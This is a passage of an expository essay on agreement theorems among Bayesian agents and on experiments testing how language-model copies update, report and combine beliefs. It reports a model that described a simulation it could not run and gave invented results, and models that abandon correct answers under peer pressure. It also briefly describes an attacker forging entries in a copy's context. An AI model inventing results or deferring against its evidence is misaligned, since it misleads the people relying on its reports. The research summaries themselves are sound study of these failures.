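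The copies can disagree openly even if none of this happens. B's context may be short, accurate and free of assigned roles, but if A cannot rule out the alternatives, the assumptions are still not common knowledge.

The fourth assumption fails if someone may have altered B's context. An attacker could insert a false test result that looks like B's own earlier output, and B would update on it. Deleting text usually leaves B with less evidence. But if the deleted text recorded that someone added a cache, and B treats the lack of a record as proof that nobody did, B has again updated on a falsehood.

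Finally, A may not know whether a message came from B. If a person or a different model wrote it, the writer may have a different prior or update by a different rule, so the first two assumptions are in doubt. If A accepts a forged message as B's, A breaks the fourth. A can avoid this by allowing for forgery, but then A no longer knows B's posterior for certain.

Common p-belief gives a rough measure of how much this matters. Suppose A and B both give repair X a prior probability of 0.5. Only B sees a signal, which is 80% reliable. It points to X, so B's posterior is 0.8. B sends A a message reporting the signal, but both copies know there is a 10% chance that an attacker replaces it with one that names X whatever the signal showed. A receives a message that names X.

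The probability of such a message is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. Given the message, A assigns a probability of 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, to B's signal pointing to X. A's posterior for X is therefore 0.91 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.2, or about 0.75. The copies' posteriors are common 0.91-belief, so Neeman's limit on the difference between them is 0.09. The actual difference is about 0.05.

Trust is harder to maintain in larger groups. Suppose each of 100 copies has an independent 99% chance of having received its opening instructions unaltered. A copy with the right instructions is 99% sure that any one other copy has them too, but only about 37% (0.99⁹⁹) sure that all the others do. Two copies can therefore rely on the instructions to act together, but a plan that needs all 100 to follow it will probably fail.

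## Reaching agreement by exchanging opinions: how long it takes and what it is worth

Aumann's theorem applies to agents whose posteriors are already common knowledge. Agents with private evidence have to reach that point by telling each other their posteriors, but each may then revise their own, making the ones they just exchanged out of date. In 1982 the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied agents who keep taking turns announcing their current probability for an event. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number, and then updates.

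If the number of states is finite, the agents eventually stop learning from each other's announcements, because they can only rule out so many states. Both posteriors are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal. This requires honest agents and reliable delivery of messages. Each agent also has to know what the other might have seen in order to work out which states an announcement rules out.

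In Aumann's coin example, two agents each toss the same coin once in private and arrive at posteriors of 2/3 and 1/3 for heads. After one round of exchanging opinions, both are at 1/2. In general, an agent who considers every bias of the coin equally likely and then sees h heads in n tosses gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss.

Aumann argued that the agents would also eventually agree if neither knew how many tosses the other had made, though it could take longer. Suppose each agent is equally likely to get one toss or four, and knows only its own number. Both toss four times. Agent 1 gets three heads and agent 2 gets one, so their posteriors are again 2/3 and 1/3. They announce them at the same time.

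| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before talking | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| After one round | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| After two rounds | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After the first round, agent 1 thinks that agent 2 probably tossed only once, so it gives its own evidence more weight and moves only to 0.55. But if agent 2 had tossed once and got tails, hearing 2/3 would have moved it to 0.52. Agent 2 announces 0.45 instead, so agent 1 can tell that agent 2 tossed four times. Agent 2 learns the same about agent 1, and both move to 1/2 because four of the eight tosses were heads.

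### A limit on the number of messages

Aaronson proved that agents with a common prior can reach approximate agreement in a modest number of messages. Two agents (ε, δ)-agree if their estimates differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and agents with a common prior (ε, δ)-agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages. Aaronson had initially suspected that the exchange, though certain to end, might take extremely long, and that this was why honest, rational people could go on disagreeing.

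The proof tracks the expected square of the agents' estimates, which rises as they learn more. For example, an agent that hasn't seen how a fair coin landed estimates the probability of heads as 0.5, and the square of that is 0.25. An agent that has seen the coin estimates 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the average square is 0.5.

Let f be the quantity the agents are estimating, which lies between 0 and 1. Let a be A's estimate when it speaks, and b be B's estimate after hearing it. E stands for the average over all states, weighted by the common prior.

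1. Take all the states in which A would announce a particular number, say 0.7. Across those states, f averages 0.7. B's own evidence divides this set into smaller cells, so B's new estimates also average 0.7 across it.
2. The same holds for every number A might announce, so E[ab] = E[a²].
3. It follows that E[(b − a)²] = E[b²] − 2E[ab] + E[a²] = E[b²] − E[a²].
4. If the agents do not yet (ε, δ)-agree, a and b differ by more than ε with probability above δ. Then E[(b − a)²] is greater than δε², so E[b²] exceeds E[a²] by more than δε².
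5. B speaks next. By the same steps, the expected square of A's new estimate exceeds E[b²] by more than δε², unless the agents now agree.
6. No estimate is above 1, so no expected square is either. The agents therefore run out of room after at most 1/(δε²) messages.

The limit is 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 messages if ε and δ are both 0.1, and a million if both are 0.01. A closer count divides these limits by four. If f averages m, the expected square is at least m² from the start and can never exceed m, so it can rise by at most m − m², which is never more than 1/4. The limit when ε and δ are both 0.1 is then 250 messages.

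In an example of Aaronson's, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. The first step of the proof implies that once Alice has told Bob her number, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average, though it might turn out to be 85% or 95%. This is strange because people rarely start an argument expecting the other person's estimate to match theirs on average.

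The limit does not depend on how much the agents know, so it is the same for two agents who have each read a million documents as for two who have read one page each. But the probability of 1 − δ is calculated from the shared prior, so if that prior is badly wrong, the true state may be one in which the agents are still far apart. In some cases the agents also come very close and then disagree sharply one message later.

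The exchange can take almost 1/ε² messages. Aaronson constructs a case in which A and B each hold a row of random bits, and the answer depends on products of one bit from each row. A's first announcement reveals A's first bit. B then multiplies it by B's own first bit, which moves B's estimate away from A's again. B's announcement moves A's estimate away from B's in the same way, and this continues along the rows. Announcing estimates is a poor method here, because two short messages would be enough. Each agent could send its first few bits at once, with more random noise on each bit than on the one before, so that the disagreement gradually disappears.

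### Shorter messages, larger groups and computing time

A probability can have infinitely many decimal places, so a single announcement might contain a lot of information. Aaronson therefore adds a version with two-bit messages. It uses an imaginary bystander, Charlie, who has the same prior as the agents and hears every message but has no evidence of his own, much like Samet's detective Dummy. Both agents can work out Charlie's estimate. The speaker sends "high" if its estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise.

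The number of messages is still at most a constant times 1/(δε²). The constant in the proof is 3,072, which Aaronson did not try to reduce. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the bound is about three million messages, though together they come to less than a megabyte.

The number of messages needed grows with the size of the group and also depends on who can talk to whom. For N agents, order Nd²/(δε²) messages are enough for every pair to (ε, δ)-agree, where d is the diameter of the network, the number of steps between the two agents farthest apart. If 99 agents all talk to one central agent, d is 2 and Nd² is 400. If the same 100 agents form a ring and talk only to their neighbours, d is 50 and Nd² is 250,000. To make it likely that all pairs agree at the same time, δ has to be smaller by a factor of N², which makes the message bound 10,000 times larger for both networks.

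Computing the estimates is much harder than exchanging them. To find its exact estimate, an agent may have to consider every state that fits the conversation so far, and 10,000 yes-or-no facts allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. Aaronson's agents instead randomly sample states that fit their evidence and, for each one, simulate what the other agent would have seen and said. A tiny sampling error could still turn a "medium" message into a "high" one, so the agents add random noise to their messages to hide such errors.

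The number of samples does not depend on how much evidence the agents have, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When ε and δ are both 0.1, the exponent is about a billion. Aaronson concedes this is not practical, though he expects others can improve the method considerably.

### Many objectives and no common prior

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption of a common prior and considers N agents, some human and some AI, who discuss M objectives. Each objective scores every possible state from 0 to 1, for example by how harmless an AI system's answer is. Each agent calculates its expected score for each objective from its own prior and evidence. The agents agree if, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

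Agreement in this sense covers only estimates, and the definition does not require them to be correct. Nayebi presents the model as one of aligning AI with human values, but it is a model of agents with the same goals, because they all use the same scores and can disagree only about which state they are in. The agents can also agree on what to do, by giving a state a score of 1 if a certain action is best there and 0 if it is not.

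If the largest objective has D states, Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages is of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

The first term counts the messages needed to find a common prior. The agents exchange estimates until their beliefs could have come from one prior, as in Hellman's example with eight states, where the agents' evidence made the difference between their priors irrelevant. Each of the N agents can split its partition of D states at most D − 1 times. Nayebi argues that, as long as the agents disagree, at least one will split its partition within order N messages, which gives order N²D messages per objective. The second term counts the messages needed to reach agreement from the common prior with Aaronson's method for groups.

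The number of states, D, quickly dominates the bound. For two agents with one objective and ε and δ at 0.1, the second term is 1.28 million. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe the state, D is about a billion and the first term is about 4 billion. Each additional fact doubles the first term. Aaronson's bound, which assumes a common prior, does not contain D.

But Nayebi's argument for the first term seems too strong. Suppose A gives repair X a prior probability of 0.5 and B gives it 0.01. Each knows the other's prior, and neither has private evidence. No announcement can split either agent's partition, so they will repeat 0.5 and 0.01 forever. The bound can hold only if the agents have enough private evidence to reveal.

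Nayebi also proves lower bounds. For some objectives and priors, the agents need at least order MN² log(1/ε) bits, whatever method they use. The minimum rises to order MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) for methods that first find a common prior in a standard way and in which no single bit shifts the probabilities by more than a fixed factor. The term ν measures the distance between the agents' priors and is similar to Hellman's measure. If the agents have a common prior, ν is 0 and the number of states, D, no longer affects the minimum.

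Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values in an AI system is intractable, and that people should settle on a short list of values. The general lower bound supports this only if the full list is extremely long. Ignoring the unknown constant, MN² log₂(1/ε) is about 27,000 bits, or three kilobytes, for two agents, 1,000 objectives and an ε of 0.01. The term Dν is a more serious obstacle, because D can be enormous even for a single objective.

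For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi's upper bound on the time grows exponentially with D. Even for two agents with a common prior, one objective and tolerances of 1/2, the bound is a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. It applies to one method of sampling, so a better method might be much faster. But Nayebi shows that for some priors, every method of this type needs a number of samples exponential in D.

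### Agreeing without learning anything

Agents can agree long before they have pooled their evidence, which is how Aaronson's bound can be independent of the amount of evidence they have. Like the two firms in Lehrer and Samet's example, they may agree before they have said anything. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives an example in which two agents, A and B, each see one random bit, 0 or 1, and must say how likely it is that the bits match. Whatever A sees, B's bit is equally likely to be the same or different, so A says 1/2. B says 1/2 for the same reason, and neither learns anything. If each had stated its bit instead, both would have known the answer, and their posterior would have been either 0 or 1.

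Copies of a model could easily end up in this position. Suppose one copy reads which of two date formats a program writes, and another reads which of the two the next program expects. If both formats are equally common, each copy puts the probability that the programs work together at 1/2. If their instructions are to compare probabilities until they agree, they will stop at once.

The two bits are complements, because each is useless without the other. Frongillo and colleagues show that agreement does imply accuracy when the agents' signals are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. They measure a signal's worth by how much it reduces the expected squared error of an estimate. The table compares the matching bits with the earlier repair example, in which each agent has an independent signal that is 80% reliable.

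| | Repair signals | Matching bits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error with no signal | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| With one signal | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| With both signals | 0.118 | 0 |
| Worth of a signal on its own | 0.09 | 0 |
| Worth of a signal to someone who has the other | 0.042 | 0.25 |

The exact condition has the name rectangle substitutes. Let Y be the quantity in question, σ be A's signal and τ be B's. Let S be any set of signals that A might have and T any set that B might have. Write μ for the expected value of Y given whatever its subscripts specify. The condition is that for every S and T,

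E[(Y − μ_Sτ)²] − E[(Y − μ_στ)²] ≤ E[(Y − μ_ST)²] − E[(Y − μ_σT)²]

where all the averages are over cases in which σ is in S and τ is in T. The left side is what A's signal is worth to someone who knows B's signal. The right side is what it is worth to someone who knows only that B's signal is in T. The condition has to hold for every S and T because a conversation gradually narrows down the signals that each agent might have, and signals that were substitutes at first could become complements on the way.

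If the substitutes condition holds and the agents talk until E[(a − b)²]/4 is at most ε, each agent's estimate has an expected squared distance of at most 10ε^(1/3) from the pooled posterior. To see why, suppose the range from 0 to 1 is divided into short intervals. Because the agents nearly agree, B can usually guess which interval contains A's estimate and would learn little from being told. To someone who knows only the interval, the rest of A's signal is worth little, because it can only move the estimate within that interval. By the substitutes condition, it is worth no more to B. So learning A's entire signal would hardly change B's estimate, which is therefore already close to the pooled posterior.

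The guarantee is loose. Squared distances between probabilities never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.001, which means the agents' estimates typically differ by less than about 0.06. To guarantee that each estimate is typically within 0.1 of the pooled posterior, the agents would have to agree to within about 0.00006. However, if the signals violate the condition by some amount on average, the bound grows by only that amount. The condition also prevents estimates that have become very close from later moving far apart.

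Whether copies of a model can rely on this depends on how their work is divided. When copies look for the same fault in different logs, their information will often be substitutable. But if each copy reads one side of an interface, as in the date format example, their information is complementary, and they should share what they have read instead of their opinions about it.

### Calibration instead of perfect reasoning

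It is hard for a person or a machine to update perfectly on a known prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) requires only a good track record. Suppose a doctor and a predictive model discuss a new patient every day. They take turns stating a probability until their estimates are within ε of each other, and then they learn the outcome.

The model is conversation-calibrated if its probabilities are right on average for every combination of its current probability and the one the doctor has just stated. For example, on days when the doctor says 0.4 and the model then outputs 0.7 in the same round, the event should happen 70% of the time. If the doctor meets the same condition, then over a long enough series of days they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a share δ of the days. Aaronson found the same number of rounds for perfect Bayesians.

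The proof is also similar. Suppose the doctor's estimate is a, the model's next estimate is b, and the model is right on average for every pair of a and b. Moving from a to b then reduces the expected squared error by E[(b − a)²]. While the two estimates differ by more than ε on more than a fraction δ of days, each round reduces the error by more than δε². The error cannot fall below 0, so this can continue for only a limited number of rounds.

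It follows that the agents' predictions become more accurate the longer they talk. Their final predictions are better than either agent's first ones but may still be far from the pooled posterior. Two agents who face the matching-bits problem every day and always say 1/2 are perfectly calibrated, since the bits match half the time.

Collina and colleagues give an efficient way to make any predictive model approximately meet the condition by adjusting its predictions based on past outcomes. Bayesian agents with a correct prior meet it automatically. In a larger group, it is enough for one central party and each of the others to be calibrated with respect to each other. But the condition only makes sense if the parties have many similar conversations and find out who was right. Without such feedback, two agents who face an unusual question once would need to be Bayesians with a shared prior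 to get the same guarantee.

### Exchanging preferred actions

Agents can also tell each other which action they prefer instead of how likely something is. In the version Collina and colleagues study, two parties agree when each thinks the other's action is within ε of the best one. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 if ε and δ are both 0.1. The maximum is lower than when they exchange probabilities because each round of disagreement raises their expected utility by δε, whereas with probabilities it reduces the squared error by only δε².

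But the agents may agree sooner only because they are telling each other less. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, give an example with three random bits, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each of which is +1 or −1. A sees b₁ and b₃, and B sees b₂. The agents have to choose between action 1 and action 0. The probability that action 1 is right is

0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

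Suppose b₁ is +1, b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1. The table shows what the agents tell each other.

| Speaker | If they exchange probabilities | If they exchange actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | Action 1 |
| B | 0.55 | Action 1 |
| A | 0.45 | Action 1 |

When A and B exchange probabilities, A's first probability reveals b₁ and B's answer reveals b₂, so A can work out that action 0 is slightly better. If they exchange only actions, B prefers action 1 whether b₂ is +1 or −1, so A learns nothing from B's answer and never changes its mind. Agents who exchange actions choose the worse action in a quarter of all cases, while those who exchange accurate probabilities always choose the better one. Shi and colleagues also tested this with language models.

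In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) define a task's communication complexity, CC, as the fewest bits agents with the same goal need to exchange to achieve a given result, however hard it is to find the right messages. They construct tasks in which agents who exchange preferred actions agree immediately but get a utility of at most 2^(−CC/2), when they could have got almost 1, so agents can lose more as tasks require more communication.

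In the simplest version, A and B each see a random number from 0 to 15 and have to name the remainder when the sum of the two is divided by 16. A correct answer is worth 1 if it is 0 and slightly less otherwise. Each agent considers all 16 remainders equally likely, so both prefer to answer 0. Neither learns anything from hearing that the other also prefers 0. They agree at once and are right one time in 16. If each had sent its number, which takes eight bits in total, they could have been right every time. With numbers from 0 to 1,023 and a divisor of 1,024, sending both numbers would take 20 bits, and the answer they agree on without doing so would be right only one time in 1,024. With numbers from 0 to 1 and a divisor of 2, the task is the matching-bits problem.

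Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that agents cannot do much worse than this if they are in lasting agreement, meaning that no further exchange of preferred actions would change their choice. When utilities are never negative, such agents get at least 2^(−CC/2) times the utility that CC bits could have achieved. The guarantee weakens towards 2^(−CC) as more agents share the information. Reaching lasting agreement can also be slow. If each agent could have made any of n observations, it may take on the order of n rounds, even in tasks where a few well-chosen bits would be enough. With a million possible observations, that means on the order of a million rounds, although an agent could send its observation in 20 bits.

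Bedaywi and colleagues instead choose the messages to suit the task. Their algorithm sorts each agent's possible observations into classes, so that knowing only the classes makes little difference to what any short conversation can achieve. The agents then tell each other which classes their observations belong to. The number of bits they exchange does not depend on n, but it can grow exponentially with CC. An efficient algorithm that has to find perfect messages cannot avoid some such growth unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

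The algorithm works well whenever CC is small, including on tasks covered by the substitutes condition or by a weaker condition that Collina and others introduced in 2026. But it needs a complete list of what each agent might observe, with the probability of every combination, and copies of a model reading unfamiliar documents have no such list.

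## Whether language models update and report beliefs well enough

The proofs about Bayesian agents assume that every agent updates by Bayes' rule and reports the result honestly and exactly. A copy of a language model may instead draw the wrong conclusion from its evidence, or draw the right one and then send a message that misleads its partner.

### Updating on evidence

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared language models with an exact Bayesian calculation in two guessing games. In ProteinWorld, a model must identify one of eight invented proteins. It receives a prior, a choice of six experiments, and the probability of each result for each protein, so there is one correct posterior after every experiment. The other game is Twenty Questions about animals. Nobody can write down the correct probabilities for every animal and question, so Filbry and colleagues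 took them from the model's own answers and checked whether its overall beliefs followed from them.

Five models first played without writing out any working. By the end of both games, each gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments did. Three of the models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out their working before they answer. With reasoning on, their posteriors in ProteinWorld were almost exact, and Google's Gemma-4-31B did as well as the Bayesian program. The table shows Gemma's posteriors in a smaller world with four proteins, after one measurement had nearly ruled out two of them.

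| Protein | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Nebulase | 0.357 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Without reasoning, the model favoured the right protein, but at odds of less than 2 to 1 instead of 29 to 1. A partner who heard the model's odds would learn which protein the evidence supported but not how strongly.

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the posterior, so the player has to simulate the experiments. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need to simulate but could not run code. It described a simulation anyway and reported invented results, assigning a probability of 0.85 to a protein whose true posterior was 0.26. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it gave that protein a probability of exactly 0, which no later evidence could have raised. Once it could run code, it wrote a correct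 simulation and got 0.27.

Current models can therefore do the arithmetic of Bayes' rule if they have time to reason and the right tools. But ProteinWorld supplies every probability the calculation needs, whereas a copy at work has to judge for itself how reliable a log entry is. Twenty Questions is closer to this situation, and reasoning helped less there. Even Gemma-4-31B's beliefs stayed mostly consistent for only about ten questions.

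### The same model in separate conversations

Filbry and colleagues also asked three models for the probabilities of real future events, putting logically related questions in separate conversations, which is close to asking several copies of the same model. For almost every model and type of question, more than half of the answers contradicted each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that a non-Democrat would. It gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass region by a certain date, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

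Copies that answered this way would fail the betting test, even though they have the same weights and have read almost nothing. A dealer could charge their shared funds 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05 for two contracts, one on each election result, that together pay exactly 1.

The contradictions mostly disappeared when the models answered related questions in one conversation. Gemini's rate fell to 10%, and Gemma-4-31B contradicted itself in only one of 30 cases. A model that can see its earlier answers can make new ones consistent with them, but separate copies can't see each other's answers unless someone shares them. The rates somewhat overstate the problem, because Filbry and colleagues counted every contradiction, including small ones that random sampling alone can produce.

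### Changes of belief that can be predicted

Because a Bayesian agent's possible posteriors average out to its prior, it can't predict which way its own belief will move. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this to test six models as they reasoned step by step about future events, contested opinions, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. A separate model read each step and rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly the text supported a given answer. He and colleagues then fitted the line

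change in belief = M × current belief + constant

For a Bayesian, M should be close to 0. M was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, so the models tended to move further towards whatever they already believed. M averaged 0.04 for future events, 0.09 for research papers and 0.10 for opinions. When M is 0.10, a belief of 0.8 gains 0.06 more in a single step than a belief of 0.2. Instructions to think critically made almost no difference.

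If the same line described two copies working on one question, each step would multiply the gap between their beliefs by 1 + M. With M at 0.10, a gap of 0.10 would grow to about 0.26 after ten steps, even if neither copy read anything new.

A model that updates correctly can still have a positive M. If it starts out too cautious, giving a probability of 0.6 to events that happen 90% of the time, correct updating would predictably raise its probabilities. That movement should make its forecasts more accurate, but He and colleagues found that set-ups with M further from zero had less accurate forecasts. At an M of about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than giving every event a probability of 50%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

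He and colleagues also had two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question. For questions about future events, M was not clearly different from 0 in any of 18 set-ups. For questions about research papers, it was positive in all 18 and clearly above 0 in 11. This kind of debate may therefore help with some subjects, but it doesn't solve the problem for all of them.

### Sending probabilities or preferred actions

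An agent that updates correctly still has to choose what to tell its partner. Shi and colleagues' example with three random bits, in which agents who exchange only actions choose wrongly a quarter of the time, is a small case of a task called chained parity. In general there are K random bits, b₁ to b_K, each either +1 or −1. A sees the odd-numbered bits and B sees the even-numbered ones. Let Sⱼ be the product of the first j bits. The probability that action 1 is right is

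0.5 + α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α_K S_K

where the weights α₁ to α_K are positive and add up to less than 0.5. Neither agent can calculate this alone, because every product after the first contains bits from both. If they exchange exact probabilities, they can build it up one term at a time:

1. A knows b₁, which is also S₁. Every later product contains b₂, which could equally well be +1 or −1, so for A those terms average out to zero. A announces 0.5 + α₁S₁.
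2. B works out S₁ from this number and multiplies it by b₂ to get S₂. B announces 0.5 + α₁S₁ + α₂S₂.
3. A works out S₂ from B's number, multiplies it by b₃ to get S₃, and adds the next term. The agents continue in this way until they have used every bit.

The last number is the pooled posterior. This works if different bits always lead to different sums, because each message then reveals all the products so far. The message that adds the term with weight αₖ lowers the expected squared error by αₖ², so weights of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 give reductions of 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.01.

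Whenever α₁ is greater than α₂, agents who exchange only preferred actions share one bit in A's first message and nothing after that, just as in the three-bit example. This is true even if there are thirty bits to share.

Shi and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on this task. Those that sent probabilities came close to the lowest possible error over five rounds, while those that sent actions stopped improving, as the theory predicts.

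### The maze experiments

Shi and colleagues then gave pairs of ready-made language models a less artificial task. Each pair had to cross a 36-cell maze, and each agent had a map of a different half. The agents exchanged four messages before every move, and one wrong move ended the attempt. Four models each made ten attempts at 30 mazes.

The agents sent either the move they preferred or the probability they gave to each of the four directions. For three of the four models, sending probabilities worked no better than sending moves, and for the fourth it helped only slightly. The probabilities did not reliably reflect how often the models were right, so a partner had little to gain from them.

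Shi and colleagues corrected the agents' stated probabilities with a small network trained on 100 other mazes. The network took the probabilities an agent stated and those its partner had just sent, and learned how often each move was right in such cases. Agents that exchanged the corrected probabilities solved at least twice as many mazes after four messages, whichever model they used.

The shortest path has ten moves, so a small improvement in accuracy per move greatly increases the number of mazes solved. An agent that gets 90% of its moves right will finish about 35% of ten-move mazes, while one that gets 96.5% right will finish about 70%.

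Some of the gain also had little to do with sharing evidence. The mazes run from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal probabilities for down and right. They also asked a model for ten separate answers and sent the share that favoured each move.

| Model | Stated probabilities compared with moves | Ten sampled answers compared with stated probabilities | Trained correction compared with the simple rule |
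|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Slightly better | Better | – |
| GPT-5 | Similar or worse | – | Slightly better |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Similar or worse | Similar | Similar |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Similar or worse | – | – |

Most of GPT-5.4-nano's gain apparently came from learning that these mazes rarely go up or left. Only the GPT-5 results give some evidence that corrected probabilities help agents combine what they know, and the difference is small.

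Shi and colleagues also let GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano send whole written responses. The models solved almost no mazes this way, although 18 cells of map would easily fit in a message and GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when it had the full map. Being allowed to share evidence was not enough, because the agents had to pick out the useful part and the partner had to use it. The set-up may have made this harder, because the models were prompted to hurry and could write only about 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning.

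A copy also may not act on the probabilities it states. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, cites experiments by Yamin and others in which models' decisions systematically failed to match the probabilities they gave. A partner therefore can't simply calculate what a copy will do from its stated belief.

### Deference and false agreement

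An agent that defers to its partner moves towards the partner's view whatever its own evidence suggests. In Shi and colleagues' model of this, an agent with belief p, who has just heard the probability q, reports

0.5 + c(p − 0.5) + λ(q − 0.5)

The number c is above 1 if the agent exaggerates its confidence and below 1 if the agent understates it. The number λ measures deference. An exact report has c = 1 and λ = 0.

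In the three-bit example, A announces 0.70. If B answers exactly, it reports 0.55, and A moves to 0.45 and chooses action 0. If B instead defers to A with λ = 0.8, it reports 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.71. A expects to hear either 0.55 or 0.85, depending on B's bit. Since 0.71 is closer to 0.85, A concludes that B's bit is +1 and raises its own probability to 0.95, treating B's deference to its opinion as new evidence. Both agents then favour action 1.

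If A knew that λ was 0.8, it could subtract 0.16 from B's report and recover 0.55. A correction trained on past conversations can learn to do this, but it needs the previous message as well as the current one, because the size of the distortion depends on what B had just heard. When Shi and colleagues added exaggeration and deference to the messages of networks trained on mazes, performance fell from round to round. A correction that used both messages recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

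In practice, language models defer to each other. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which debate made groups of models less accurate, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because some models gave up correct answers under pressure from the others. It attributes this largely to training that rewards models for pleasing people, which also discourages them from disagreeing. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) suggests that the first argument in a debate can also pull later speakers towards it.

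Deference can also turn a small misunderstanding into complete agreement on the wrong answer. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, simulated groups of 20 agents discussing an invented policy. A program stored each agent's belief as a number, and a language model put it into words, then read those words and turned them back into a number for the listeners. Akbar and colleagues made the listeners highly deferential, so they moved most of the way to whatever they heard. The average belief started at 0.50.

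| Model | Belief on which the group agreed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 |

Every model passed beliefs on fairly accurately, with a correlation of at least 0.94 between what the speaker believed and what listeners took from the message. But for the last two models, the errors mostly went in one direction. If each retelling lowers a belief by 0.01, 35 retellings lower it from 0.50 to 0.15. The results show that copies can agree closely on a number that none of their evidence supports. They don't show how far these models would drift on their own, because Akbar and colleagues set the amount of deference themselves and used a single topic.

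### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

Copies of a model can agree on a wrong answer without seeing each other's answers, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Different models also tend to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

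Models were more likely to share errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. So although better models make fewer mistakes, asking another model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose N estimates each have an error with variance σ² (the average squared error, if the errors average zero), and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

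(σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If the errors were independent, the average of n estimates would have variance σ²/n. The N correlated estimates are therefore worth as much as

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. As N grows, n approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Correlation of errors | 5 copies | 20 copies | 100 copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
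| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged the same items, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model.

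Correlated errors also weaken the remedies for the unilateralist's curse. If five agents act on their average estimate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they take an action worth −1 about 10% of the time. The rate is 1% if their errors are independent and 16% for one agent alone.

For copies of a single model, the correlation between their errors depends on how much the model's accuracy varies from question to question. Suppose a model gives the right answer 80% of the time. If it has an 80% chance of being right on every question, the copies' errors are independent, and a majority vote among many copies will almost always be right. If it always gets the same 80% of questions right and the other 20% wrong, the correlation is 1 and extra copies don't improve accuracy.

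Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, found that real models are much closer to the second case. They tested 13 small models, each in groups of up to 30 copies. When the copies made rough numerical estimates, their shared errors accounted for about 87% of the squared error, so averaging reduced the typical error by only about 6%. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34% of the time and at least one of 30 copies was right 54% of the time, but voting closed almost none of that gap.

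Accuracy on these problems rose by about 27 percentage points when the copies could read each other's answers and revise their own. But the gain was the same with one partner as with 29, so it probably came mostly from having another chance to think. Most of the models had to give their first answer before any explanation, so they had more room to improve than a model that reasons first would.

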